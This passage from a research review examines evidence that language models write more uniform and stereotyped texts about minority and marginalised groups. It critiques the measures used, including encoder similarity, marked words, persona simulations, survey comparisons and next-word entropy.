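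A marked word shows that descriptions of a group differ from the default on average, but not that they resemble one another. Suppose "resilience" occurs in 20 percent of texts about one group and 2 percent of texts about another, so it is strongly marked for the first. Two random texts about the first group will differ in whether they contain the word 32 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the second. By this measure, a marked word makes a group look more uniform only if nearly every text about the group contains it.

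In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) studied caricature, which they define as text that makes a group recognizable by exaggerating what distinguishes it. GPT-4 discussed the topic when it wrote online comments about computers and electronics as "a person", but focused on identity and LGBTQ+ activism when it wrote them as a nonbinary person.

To score exaggeration, the researchers collected comments by each persona with no set topic, and comments on each topic by an unspecified person. The words that distinguish the two sets define a direction in embedding space that runs from the topic to the persona. Let s_t be the average cosine similarity between this direction and the comments by an unspecified person, s_p the average for the comments with no topic, and s_pt the average for the persona's comments on the topic. Then

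$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{s_{pt} - s_t}{s_p - s_t}$$

The score is 0 if the persona discusses the topic as an unspecified person would, and 1 if its comments focus on identity as much as they do when there is no topic.

Of the 15 personas, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative ones had the highest average exaggeration scores in the forum comments, while the scores for women and Asian people were low. General topics such as health led to more exaggeration than specific ones. A low score does not rule out stereotypes. For example, when GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no topic set, it described how much easier a new vacuum cleaner had made the cleaning.

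Conservatives are neither a small nor a low-status group in the United States, so their high score suggests that exaggeration depends on how strongly a label is associated with particular topics. The score is also an average position along one direction, so a group's comments could score high and still vary widely in other ways.

### 52,000 short texts about eight groups

Lee and colleagues measured how much ChatGPT's texts about each group varied, using cosine similarity to compare texts from the same prompt. The 52,000 texts covered men and women from each of four racial or ethnic groups, in 13 formats such as biographies, social media profiles and horror stories.

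Texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33, 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations, respectively. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037. The first row of the table shows these results, and the other rows show results from other encoders, the models that turn finished texts into embeddings. The last three are Sentence-BERT models, trained to compare sentences.

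| Encoder | African vs White | Asian vs White | Hispanic vs White | Women vs men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, second-to-last layer | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.037 |
| BERT, third-to-last layer | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.049 |
| RoBERTa, second-to-last layer | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| RoBERTa, third-to-last layer | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.087 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.090 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.069 |
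| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.036 |

The racial gaps are positive in every row, although the Hispanic gap is more than twice as large with one encoder as with another. The gender gap comes largely from texts about Hispanic people. In the main analysis, texts about Hispanic women were 0.12 standard deviations more alike than texts about Hispanic men, while there was no detectable difference between texts about White women and White men. With two of the Sentence-BERT models, texts about White and Asian men were slightly more alike than texts about White and Asian women.

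The reported margins of error are too small, because the statistical model treated the overlapping pairs as almost 13 million independent observations. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two pairs that share a text. For n texts, the true variance of the average score is then larger than the independent calculation implies by a factor of

$$1 + 2(n-2)\rho$$

If n is 500 and ρ is 0.1, the factor is about 100, so the real margin of error is ten times the reported one. The correlation cannot exceed 0.5, and at that value the real margin would be about 22 times the reported one. Even then, every racial gap would be at least 12 standard errors from zero, and the gender gap would be 3.5 standard errors from zero.

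The overlap between pairs therefore cannot explain the gaps. A more serious problem is that the statistical model assumed each gap was the same size in all 13 formats. Its margins of error cover the variation expected from new texts written for the same prompts, but not from new prompts.

Part of the racial gap comes from subject matter. Lee and colleagues used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together. Hardship and adversity was the main theme in 42 percent of the texts about African Americans, 26 percent about Asian Americans, 19 percent about Hispanic Americans and 4 percent about White Americans.

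Shared themes explain only part of the gap. When the researchers told ChatGPT to avoid writing about hardship and discrimination, the gap fell by about half for African Americans (to 0.15) and Asian Americans (to 0.16), but rose to 0.30 for Hispanic Americans. These changes are approximate, because the researchers standardized each set of scores separately. Texts about all three minority groups also remained more alike in stories about a chef cooking for a loved one, and when all the texts compared were mainly about hardship.

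By a simple count of topics, which needs no encoder, the texts about White Americans were instead the most concentrated. The five most common topics accounted for 70 percent of them, compared with 68 percent of the texts about African Americans, 57 percent of those about Asian Americans and 54 percent of those about Hispanic Americans.

### Did the encoder produce the gap?

Lee and Lai, two of the original researchers, later questioned their own method in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4* (2024). They argued that an encoder trained on stereotyped text might place texts about minority groups closer together regardless of content, in which case part of the measured gap would come from BERT instead of ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues' finding that BERT's embeddings for a word cluster more tightly when the word is rare makes this plausible, although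 most words in a 30-word story are common.

To avoid using encoders, Lee and Lai asked GPT-4 for single words or short expressions, such as the sport that an American named Tanisha is playing. They used 15 first names for each of the same eight groups and collected 50 answers per name in each of 18 everyday situations, including eating, commuting and waiting. They measured variety with the probability of differentiation, which is the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ.

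The answers showed no consistent gap in variety between groups. Answers about White Americans were less varied than answers about a minority group in 8 to 10 of the 18 situations and more varied in 8 to 10, depending on the minority group. Answers about men were less varied than answers about women in 9 situations and more varied in 8.

The differences between groups also changed when Lee and Lai replaced "person" with "individual" in the prompts. Only 7 of the 72 original differences fell within the new confidence intervals, whereas about 60 would have if the new wording had no effect.

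That comparison may exaggerate the instability. Some of the study's average effect sizes reach 4 or 5 standard deviations, which suggests that Lee and Lai compared the differences with the variation among their 1,000 statistical resamples, not among names. If they also treated the resamples as separate observations, the intervals would be much too narrow, and even trivial changes would count as failures to replicate. But this would not explain why the direction of the gap varied so much between situations.

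The experiment differed from the original in several ways besides the lack of an encoder, so Lee and Lai tested some of these differences one at a time. They found no consistent racial gap when they used GPT-3.5, group labels instead of names, or more general questions. With the general questions, however, answers about men were consistently more varied than answers about women. Answers about men were also consistently more varied in a pilot study with eight questions about things like cars and hobbies, in which answers about White Americans were less varied than those about African Americans.

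Without an encoder, the gender gap is sometimes clear and the racial gap is not, the reverse of the original result. But comparing single words cannot reveal similarities in plot, tone or sentence structure, such as those between the two stories that begin "In a world divided by prejudice".

The replication with other encoders only partly answers the objection. It shows that the gap does not depend on one encoder, but all of the encoders learned from large collections of English text and could share a bias. In a more informative check, Lee and colleagues removed all the words for race and gender before encoding the texts, and the racial gaps were still 0.34, 0.28 and 0.18. The encoder was therefore not reacting only to those words, though it could still have reacted to names or to themes like heritage and prejudice.

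*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses responses from 43 models to argue that answers to the same prompt have similarity scores of about 0.7 largely because they share a language, topic, style and rough length. Answers can therefore score as similar even when they express different ideas. Comparing two groups removes most of this effect, because the effect raises both groups' scores. However, the comparison does not remove the influence of what a group's name adds to the prompt, such as the suggestion that the story should be about racism.

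Swapping the group terms in finished texts would test the encoder more directly. If changing only "White" to "African" raised the measured similarity of stories about White men, the encoder would have caused the increase.

Later work has found the gap in more models, but has usually measured it with an encoder. For example, *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (Lee and Jeon, 2025) tested six models and found homogeneity bias by measuring how similar the sentences they wrote were.

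### Personas in five open models

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested whether how a prompt introduces a persona affects the model's output. They had five open models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families write self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 groups defined by race or ethnicity and gender. Some prompts told the model it was the persona, some asked it to think of such a person, and others presented the persona's identity in an interview. The researchers signalled identity with a plain label such as "Hispanic woman", a list of categories, or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia".

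Lutz and colleagues deleted the demographic terms that the responses repeated from the prompts, embedded the remaining text, and calculated the average distance between responses for the same group and type of prompt. Responses for nonbinary personas were the least varied, and responses for men were among the most varied. Responses for Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were also less varied than those for the other racial and ethnic groups. The researchers rescaled the scores for each model, so their main results show the order of the groups but not the size of the gaps between them.

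The same three groups had the most marked words, which researchers can count without an encoder. They were also among the most caricatured groups in *CoMPosT*, which used a different model and encoder. The pattern is therefore less likely to come from a single encoder.

The order does not simply follow group size, because Hispanic Americans outnumber both Black and Asian Americans. The study also does not suggest that larger models do better, since OLMo-2-7B simulated the groups best overall and Llama 3.3 70B was less successful. If limited capacity were the main cause of flattening, one would expect the larger model to do better. This is weak evidence against the capacity argument, though, because the models also differ in training, and the overall ranking also reflects stereotyping and agreement with survey answers.

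### Showing a face instead of naming a group

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so researchers can indicate a person's race or gender without naming it. In *More Distinctively Black and Feminine Faces Lead to Increased Stereotyping*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4V to write stories based on images of faces. The stories about subordinate racial and gender groups were again more uniform. They also contained more stereotypes when people had rated the faces as more typically Black or more typically feminine.

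Lee and Jeon (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Generate More Homogeneous Stories for Phenotypically Black Individuals*, extended this approach to uniformity by varying how typically Black a face looks. The models wrote stories that were more alike about people with more typically Black features. The stories differed by face, so a group label in the prompt cannot explain the result.

Even so, the model may be using the category rather than responding to each feature of the face. Suppose it treats a very typical face as Black 95 percent of the time and a less typical one 60 percent of the time. Its stories about the second face would be more varied because they would mix stories about Black people with stories about others, even if the model wrote about every person it treated as Black in the same way.

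*Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compares what models write about similar images of Black and White people. The models often described Black people as "Black" or "African-American" but did not describe White people as "white" or "Caucasian". They also used words like "urban", "low-income" and "overcome" more often for Black people. One model, LLaVA, invented a childhood in a poor neighbourhood for a Black runner.

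*When AI Describes Race?*, which includes a new set of images from Brazil, similarly reports that captioning models often treat white as the default and name other races. Once a model has described someone as Black, that label influences the rest of the story as if it had been in the prompt. Prompting with faces therefore reduces the influence of labels but does not eliminate it.

### How much comes from naming the group?

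A group label in a prompt identifies the person and also suggests that the person's identity matters to the text. A human writer asked for a 30-word story about an African American man might reasonably conclude that the story should be about being African American. If a model does the same, its stories will be more alike, even if its hidden states contain enough detail for it to write about many different people.

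The word "White" can have this effect too. Lee and colleagues printed 20 randomly chosen ChatGPT stories about White American men, and 7 of them mention privilege. Several others are about overcoming prejudice or learning to value diversity. Few ordinary stories about White men have these themes, because writers seldom mention that their characters are White.

Lee and colleagues argue that labeling people as White in the prompt makes their result conservative. Text that explicitly mentions whiteness is a narrow part of what has been written about White people, so a prompt without the label should produce even more varied text about them and widen the gap. But naming African Americans also narrows the stories, and may narrow them more. If it does, removing both labels would shrink the gap. Experiments are needed to determine which way the gap would change.

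The available evidence suggests that explicit labels widen the gap between groups. In Lutz and colleagues' study, labels led to more stereotyping and larger disparities than names and the interview format did. When Lee and Lai replaced names with labels, all three of their racial comparisons shifted towards more variety for White Americans, but the confidence intervals all still included zero, so chance could explain the shift.

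Names are an imperfect substitute for labels, because the model may not associate a surname with a race. If it doesn't, the gap will shrink for that reason alone. Lutz and colleagues also used ten names but only one label for each group, so the prompts with names were more varied.

A fair test would use only names whose group the model can identify, and compare the gaps for names and labels in the same model. If the gap were 0.33 with labels and 0.11 with names, naming the group would account for two thirds of the gap with labels. The published studies do not allow an estimate of this share for long texts. Mentioning race among other details, such as a person's job, age and home town, would also help keep it from seeming to be the subject of the story.

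When a prompt contains neither names nor group labels, models tend to write about the majority, leaving too few texts about minorities to measure how varied those texts are. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on the diversity of model output, distinguishes stereotyping from erasure, in which a group hardly appears at all.

*Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) examined stories that models wrote from prompts that did not name a group, and inferred the characters' race from their names. Minority characters appeared far more often when the prompt added a character in a subordinate position, such as a struggling student whom a star student helps. In stories by Claude 2.0, an older Anthropic model, Latino male students' share of the subordinate characters was about 1,300 times their share of the dominant ones. Such characters could have varied personalities and still play the same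 role.

### Newer models

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested how strongly seven models associate Straattaal, a Dutch variety spoken by young people of many backgrounds, with names typical of people with a migration background. The association was strongest in larger and newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Naming the ethnic groups and language varieties strengthened it further, and the larger models' scores came close to the maximum. Explicit labels thus still had a large effect on models from late 2025. However, the study measured associations, not whether the models represent the group as uniform.

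Identity labels do not account for all of the uniformity, however. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) gave a model only an identity, such as being a Republican, and found that its answers varied too little. The answers were still too uniform when the prompts also described the behaviour of particular individuals. The study calls this an architectural constraint, but it did not compare architectures, and training or the choice of prompts could also have caused it. Answers were too uniform for both groups in each comparison, so the finding does not explain why a model would give more uniform answers for minorities.

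*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) proposes measures of diversity that let users choose which differences between texts matter. This could help with the conflict between embeddings and topic counts, which measure different kinds of variety. The paper's example shows gender bias in open-ended stories by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of eight groups on models released in 2026, with or without an encoder.

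## Comparisons with what real group members say

Lutz and colleagues found that models describe nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas in less varied ways than others, but they did not compare the variety of these descriptions with that of real people's self-descriptions. The gap could therefore be a model error, or it could accurately reflect how much members of each group differ from one another.

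A model can also misrepresent groups by giving them equally varied answers, because real groups differ in how much their members vary. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) used World Values Survey data from 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories, who rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. Among people who placed their household in the lowest of ten income groups, the standard deviation of the ratings was about 45 percent above the average for all groups. In the seventh group it was about 15 percent below. Ratings also varied more among unemployed people than among employed people. If a model gave rich and poor people equally varied ratings, a study of its output alone would find no difference in variety between them, but the model would have removed more of the real variety among poor people.

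On this question the lower-status groups are the more varied ones, whereas Guinote and colleagues found the reverse for the powerless groups in their laboratory. The direction depends on the question, so each comparison needs its own human data. The useful quantity is the share of real variety that a model retains for a group:

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{\text{variety of the model's answers as group members}}{\text{variety of the members' own answers}}$$

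A share below 1 means that the model portrays the group's members as more alike than they are. If representing minorities in less detail affects the model's output, the share should be lower for minorities than for majorities. A share of 0.5 for every group would mean that the model has this problem with all groups equally.

### Members, outsiders and four models

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested their arguments about flattening and outsiders' writing by collecting free-text answers from 3,200 people in the United States. They studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender combined, age, or disability. For each identity they recruited 100 members, who spoke for themselves, and 100 outsiders, who imitated a member. They also collected 100 answers per question from each of four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna), telling the model to speak from the perspective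 of a member, such as a Black woman living in America.

The researchers asked one question about what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today, and two about opinions on political topics. For each set of identities, they chose the topics on which those groups' answers differed most. For race and gender, they also used more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message is offensive. They removed explicit identity words from all the answers before comparing them.

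Their first finding, misportrayal, is about the content of the models' answers. They used six measures to test whether a model's answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. One measure finds the member's answer and the outsider's imitation that are nearest to the model's answer in embedding space. The table shows how many comparisons, across all measures and models, found the model's answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

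| Identity in the prompt | Life in America (of 24) | Political topics (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Nonbinary person | 16 | 32 |

Answers on political topics also resembled outsiders' imitations more often than not for women (26 of 48) and Generation Z (27 of 48). The constrained tasks showed no such effect. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, writing as a person with impaired vision, mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

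The high count for White people means that misportrayal extends beyond marginalized groups. It fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that outsiders write much of the text that names White people, as well as nonbinary people and people with impaired vision. GPT-4 also exaggerated the difficulty of life in America more for White men and women than for Black men and women.

The models' answers may resemble those of outsiders partly because chatbots wrote some of the outsiders' answers. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers from human participants and looked for ones that a chatbot had probably written. The researcher found eight among the outsiders' imitations of women and none among the women's own answers. For nonbinary people, the counts were six among the imitations and two among the members' own answers. The researchers left these answers in the data. Even a few could strongly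 affect the measures based on the nearest human answer, because one chatbot-written imitation could be the closest match for many of a model's answers.

The second finding, flattening, is about variety. Wang and colleagues measured it in four ways:

- the share of words and word pairs in an answer that were rare in the other 99 answers
- the average cosine distance between the answers' embeddings
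- the trace of the embeddings' covariance matrix
- the number of points on a five-point scale that the 100 answers covered, for example from conservative to liberal

All four models gave less varied answers than real members on every question and by nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points. When the models answered as nonbinary people, they often described the same difficulty, which was having their pronouns ignored. One real participant was a transmasculine person who uses both "he" and "they", and another participant wrote about misconceptions over who counts as nonbinary.

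This shortfall affected nearly every identity, including dominant groups. Wang and colleagues plotted the variety of each group's answers, but they did not publish a table of the values or test whether marginalized groups lost a larger share. They argue that the same loss of variety does more harm to marginalized groups because others have long portrayed them as one-dimensional. The study is therefore good evidence that models from 2023 flattened people in general, but not that they flattened minorities more.

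### Whether some groups lose more than others

*This human study did not involve human subjects*, a 2026 review of research with simulated participants, reports that accuracy and variance may be lower for historically disadvantaged groups, older people and others who are poorly represented online. However, the evidence on accuracy is mixed. Lutz and colleagues compared simulated opinions with a real survey and found that the models were most accurate for Black personas and least accurate for White ones.

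Powdthavee's data allow a direct comparison of how much ratings vary within different groups. Six models from 2026 received a detailed profile of each survey respondent and predicted that person's life satisfaction. Within income groups, the real ratings had an average standard deviation of 2.17, while the average for the predictions ranged from 0.86 (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 1.64 (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The predictions therefore varied 24 to 60 percent less than the real ratings. The table shows approximate values for Claude Sonnet 5, calculated from Powdthavee's averages and percentages.

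| Income group | Real standard deviation | Claude's standard deviation | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 3.14 | 1.42 | 45% |
| 7 | 1.84 | 0.75 | 40% |
| 10 (highest) | 2.17 | 1.10 | 51% |

Claude's predictions varied far less than the survey answers for all three groups, but the reduction was not largest for the poorest. Across all ten income groups, relative spread fell as income rose, and the rate of decline in Claude and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did not differ reliably from the survey's. In the other four models it fell more steeply than in the survey, so poorer respondents tended to keep a larger share of their variety than richer ones. All six models also correctly gave more varied predictions for unemployed people than for employed people.

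This is evidence against the idea that models always flatten lower-status groups more, but the study did not report on ethnic or gender minorities. The profiles also included dozens of other facts about each person, such as religion, occupation and trust in the police. A model could use these details to vary its predictions even if it represented the group itself in little detail.

Another 2026 study, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, shows that very recent models can still lose most of the variety within a group. Jang, Min and colleagues compared simulated Koreans with respondents to national surveys. Two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of policy options 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for real respondents matched in the same way. The main model was GPT-6-sol, and each simulated person had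 an individual life story. But the main survey used a temperature of 0, which exaggerates agreement.

How much variation is lost also depends on the questions. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) divided the standard deviation of simulated answers by that of real answers for each question in four datasets. The median ratio was 0.49, 0.58 and 0.63 in three datasets and 0.99 in the fourth, though the last figure is based on only four questions from the American National Election Studies.

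Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, measured how much answers varied within ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and Middle Easterners. They had Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answer 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times as a member of each group. For each group, they computed the variance of the answers to each question, adjusted it for the length of the question's scale, and averaged the results across questions.

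Even without a persona, the model's answers varied less than real people's. Telling it to answer as a group member reduced the variance further for all ten groups, partly because the model more often gave the same answer all 500 times. The researchers also tested OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model, each trained on posts from Reddit forums for one group. Its answers varied more, often more than real people's, except for liberals and conservatives. So a model can also overstate how much a group's members disagree. Williams and colleagues show the variances only in a chart and did not test whether some groups lost a larger share of their variance than others.

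### Differences between groups

Some studies that seem to contradict these results measure something else. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, report that models do the opposite of flattening, but by flattening they mean blurring the differences between groups. They tested two Claude and two Llama models on American and international survey questions, and measured how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains:

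$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups} + \text{variance within groups}}$$

Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67 percent in the models' answers. Exaggerated differences between groups could not easily produce such a large increase alone. If a model made the gaps between groups four times as wide, the upper end of what Chen and colleagues found in a related analysis, the variance between groups would be 16 times as large, but the share explained would rise only to about 20 percent. For the share to reach 67 percent, the variance within groups would also have to fall by about 88 percent. A model can therefore exaggerate the differences between groups while understating the differences within them.

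Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, tested whether models' answers differ most between the groups that disagree most in reality. They used human data on political opinions, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites, and defined groups by up to four attributes, such as age, education and religiosity. They selected pairs of groups that disagreed strongly in the human data, had models answer as members of each group, and correlated the size of the real disagreement with the distance between the models' answers.

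The correlations ranged from −0.37, for GPT-4o on websites, to 0.30, for the small model Qwen3-8B-Base on political opinions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the models flatten the differences between groups. But, like Robbani's rank correlations, these figures do not measure the size of the differences. Selecting only pairs that disagree strongly also tends to weaken a correlation, because it narrows the range of real disagreement. The results suggest that models often misjudge which groups disagree most, but they do not measure variety within groups.

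In the same study, the researchers also averaged the last layer's hidden states over a model's responses as each persona and measured the distances between personas. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned to follow instructions, the average distance was 14.4 when the personas specified only age and gender. It fell to 5.9 when the personas also specified education, decision style and background. The researchers call this a collapse and report that instruction tuning makes it worse, since in the untuned model the distance fell only from 9.1 to 6.0.

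But the two versions end up at almost the same distance. The tuned model's distance drops more because it separates personas more widely when given only their age and gender. That fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models treat a few demographic facts as more informative than they are. The hidden states come from the model's own responses, so they partly reflect the text it generated. The study also did not compare minority personas with majority ones.

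Williams and colleagues also calculated, for every pair of questions, whether the groups that scored high on one scored high on the other. They then compared the resulting pattern of correlations with that in the real survey. The match was 0.158 for persona prompts and 0.090 for OpinionGPT, while two random halves of the human data matched at 0.999. Although OpinionGPT gave more varied answers within groups than persona prompts did, it was worse at reproducing these correlations.

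### Locating the loss

Comparisons with real people can show that a model's answers vary too little, but not where in the model the variety is lost. Answers can vary too little even if the model's knowledge is complete. Suppose the details in a profile explain 16 percent of the variance in people's life satisfaction, and the rest depends on things the profile leaves out. If a forecaster knew this relationship perfectly and predicted the average rating for each profile, the predictions would have only 40 percent of the standard deviation of the real ratings, because the square root of 0.16 is 0.4.

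Powdthavee's instructions asked for the answer that each person "would most likely" give, which encourages this kind of compression. Two ordinary statistical models, trained on real respondents' ratings, also produced predictions that varied too little. This objection does not apply to Wang and colleagues, who sampled 100 answers from the same prompt at a temperature of 1. Their result could still come from either coarse hidden states or training that favours the most common opinion, and *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* proposes similar explanations for uniform survey answers.

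Realistic variety in a model's predictions doesn't prove that it represents a group in detail either. In a further experiment, Powdthavee changed only the stated income in 2,000 of the profiles. Claude's average prediction rose by about 0.15 points for each step up the income scale, but the predictions did not become steadily less varied as income rose, the way real ratings do. When the profiles omitted income, Claude's predictions were still more varied for the people who really were poor, by almost exactly as much as before. The model reproduced the pattern from other differences among the profiles, so it did not have to represent poor people as a more varied group.

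## Whether coarse representation causes stereotyped output

Coarse representation could lead to stereotyped output in several steps. If the training text seldom distinguishes among a group's members, the model's hidden states may separate them poorly. Its descriptions of them may then resemble one another and repeat the group's stereotype. Evidence for one step does not establish the next.

Causes other than coarse representation could produce stereotyped output. The training text may contain the stereotype, in which case even a model with detailed hidden states would reproduce it. Post-training may favour typical answers. The readout may fail to use detail that the hidden states contain, as the studies with probes suggest. The software around a model may rewrite the user's prompt before the model receives it.

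### What coarseness would do by itself

A model whose representation is too coarse to tell two equally large subgroups apart learns to predict their average. If the training text calls 90 percent of one subgroup resilient and 30 percent of the other, the model calls 60 percent of each resilient. Across the whole group, it uses the word as often as the text does, so it does not exaggerate the stereotype on average. But it makes errors about individuals, calling members of the second subgroup resilient twice as often as the text does.

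The result is different if the hidden states become coarser after the model has learned its readout. For a choice between two words, the readout turns a score s into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Suppose the score for "resilient" is −1 for one subgroup and 3 for the other, which gives probabilities of 27 and 95 percent and an average of 61 percent. If the hidden states of both subgroups move to their midpoint, both scores become 1 and both probabilities become 73 percent. The average description is now more stereotyped, although the group's average hidden state has not changed. With scores of −3 and 1, the same change would lower the average probability from 39 to 27 percent. Coarsening a trained model can therefore strengthen whichever tendency the group's average already has.

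### Narrow portrayals and stereotyped ones

Many commercial image systems use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before generating the image. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, examined this step in three systems from OpenAI and Google. They wrote 280 prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room", and submitted each one both without a location and in 31 combinations of place and language.

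They scored flattening as the average of prevalence and spread. Prevalence is the share of words added for a place that are distinctive to it. Spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words.

The scores were highest for Switzerland and the Nordic contexts. The systems added words like "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" to prompts about almost any subject, and the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77 to 96 percent of prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores. Switzerland and Finland are small but wealthy, so low status does not explain this pattern.

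Urman and colleagues treat narrowness as necessary but not sufficient for stereotyping, since a system could add the same harmless word to every prompt. They therefore read the most distinctive words for each place and judged whether those words were stereotypes. They found "pyramid" and "pharaonic" for Egypt and "sombrero" and "mariachi" for Mexico.

However, the requirement that stereotyped output be narrow comes from the researchers' definition, not their findings. In the ordinary sense of the word, varied descriptions can still be stereotyped if each uses a different cliché. The score also departs from the definition. The researchers say that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, but the score is a simple average, which can be high when only one of them is. In the Swiss and Nordic contexts, only 15 to 22 percent of the added words were distinctive.

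To test whether the rewriting caused stereotyped images, the researchers gave original and rewritten prompts to two image models that do not rewrite prompts themselves. The prompts covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. Rewriting raised the average flattening score of the images from 0.75 to 0.86 in one model and from 0.85 to 0.98 in the other. Only the rewritten prompts made kangaroos distinctive of the Australian images, and pubs and cobblestones distinctive of the British ones. For India, the image models produced some cultural markers, such as bindis and curry, even from the original prompts.

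This experiment shows that the rewriting step can cause stereotyped output regardless of the image model's own representations. It does not rule out coarse representation as a cause, because the rewriter is also a language model and its representations could be coarse. But the rewriter's hidden states might distinguish many kinds of Finnish living room, and an instruction to add vivid detail could still lead it to add snow.

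### Is the model less uncertain about which word comes next?

A model might write more uniform stories about a group because it chooses each word more predictably. In January 2025, Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Homogeneity Bias as Differential Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models*, proposed this explanation. They measured predictability with entropy, where p_k is the probability of the k-th candidate for the next piece of text:

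$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Researchers showed four vision-language models 60 computer-generated faces, in pairs that differed mainly in perceived race, and collected 50 short stories about each face. They measured entropy, which is 0 bits when one candidate is certain and 2 bits when four are equally likely. In GPT-4 Turbo, entropy was significantly lower for Black people and for women, but the gaps were tiny, such as 1.04 bits against 1.06. Llama 3.2 showed the same pattern. The other two models did not, and some differences were in the opposite direction.

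In May 2025, Lee and Jeon replaced the paper with a new study that had a new title and reached a different conclusion. This time they tested six language models and named the groups in the text. For each of 200 prompts, such as one about facing a moral dilemma, each model wrote four 30-word stories, one each about a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman. In five of the six models, stories about Black people were more alike than stories about White people, by between 0.013 and 0.042 in cosine similarity. Stories about women were also more alike than stories about men in five models. The table shows the differences between Black and White men from the paper's regression tables.

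| Model | Difference in similarity | Difference in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.039 | −0.019 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.053 | −0.010 |
| Chocolatine 14B | −0.014 | 0.045 |
| Phi-4 | 0.052 | 0.000 |

If predictable word choice caused the uniformity, entropy should be lower wherever similarity is higher. In the table, only DeepSeek V3 and Chocolatine have statistically significant entropy differences. In the paper's text, the GPT-4.1 difference is also significant, and the figure for Chocolatine is 0.074 instead of 0.045. No model had a significant gender difference in entropy, even though the gender gaps in similarity were about as large as the racial ones.

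Lee and Jeon conclude that uncertainty about the next word does not explain homogeneity bias, but their evidence on race is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Both significant differences are in the predicted direction, and the two columns correlate at −0.89 across the six models. Without Chocolatine, the correlation weakens to −0.57, and six models are too few to settle the matter. The test was also imprecise. In most of the models, it had less than a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02 bits, like the one reported in January.

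The paper then infers that the cause probably lies in the models' representations or training text. That does not follow, because entropy measures how many texts a model might write, not how much their meanings differ. Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of four paraphrases of one story about overcoming prejudice. Its entropy over whole texts is 2 bits, the same as if it were equally likely to write any of four stories about a chess match, a flood, a divorce and a bakery. An encoder would give the paraphrases much more similar embeddings than the four stories. Grouping the texts by meaning before computing the entropy would give 0 bits for the paraphrases and 2 bits for the four stories.

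The two measures also differ in that similarity compares stories written for different prompts, while entropy measures how varied the likely next words are at each point within a single story. If a model gave every Black protagonist the same inner strength, whether the prompt was about a power outage or a lost relative, the stories would resemble one another even if the model still had many likely next words at each point.

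Ruling out next-word entropy would still leave several explanations. The model could represent the group coarsely, or it could represent the group in detail and still favour one theme because of post-training or because the prompt names the group. The encoder might also contribute to the gap.

### Post-training as a rival cause

Models can vary their wording while repeating the same content. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, from different stages of its training. On a creative writing task, a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the original model to 0.80 in the final reasoning version, while variety of meaning, measured as the average cosine distance between embeddings, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

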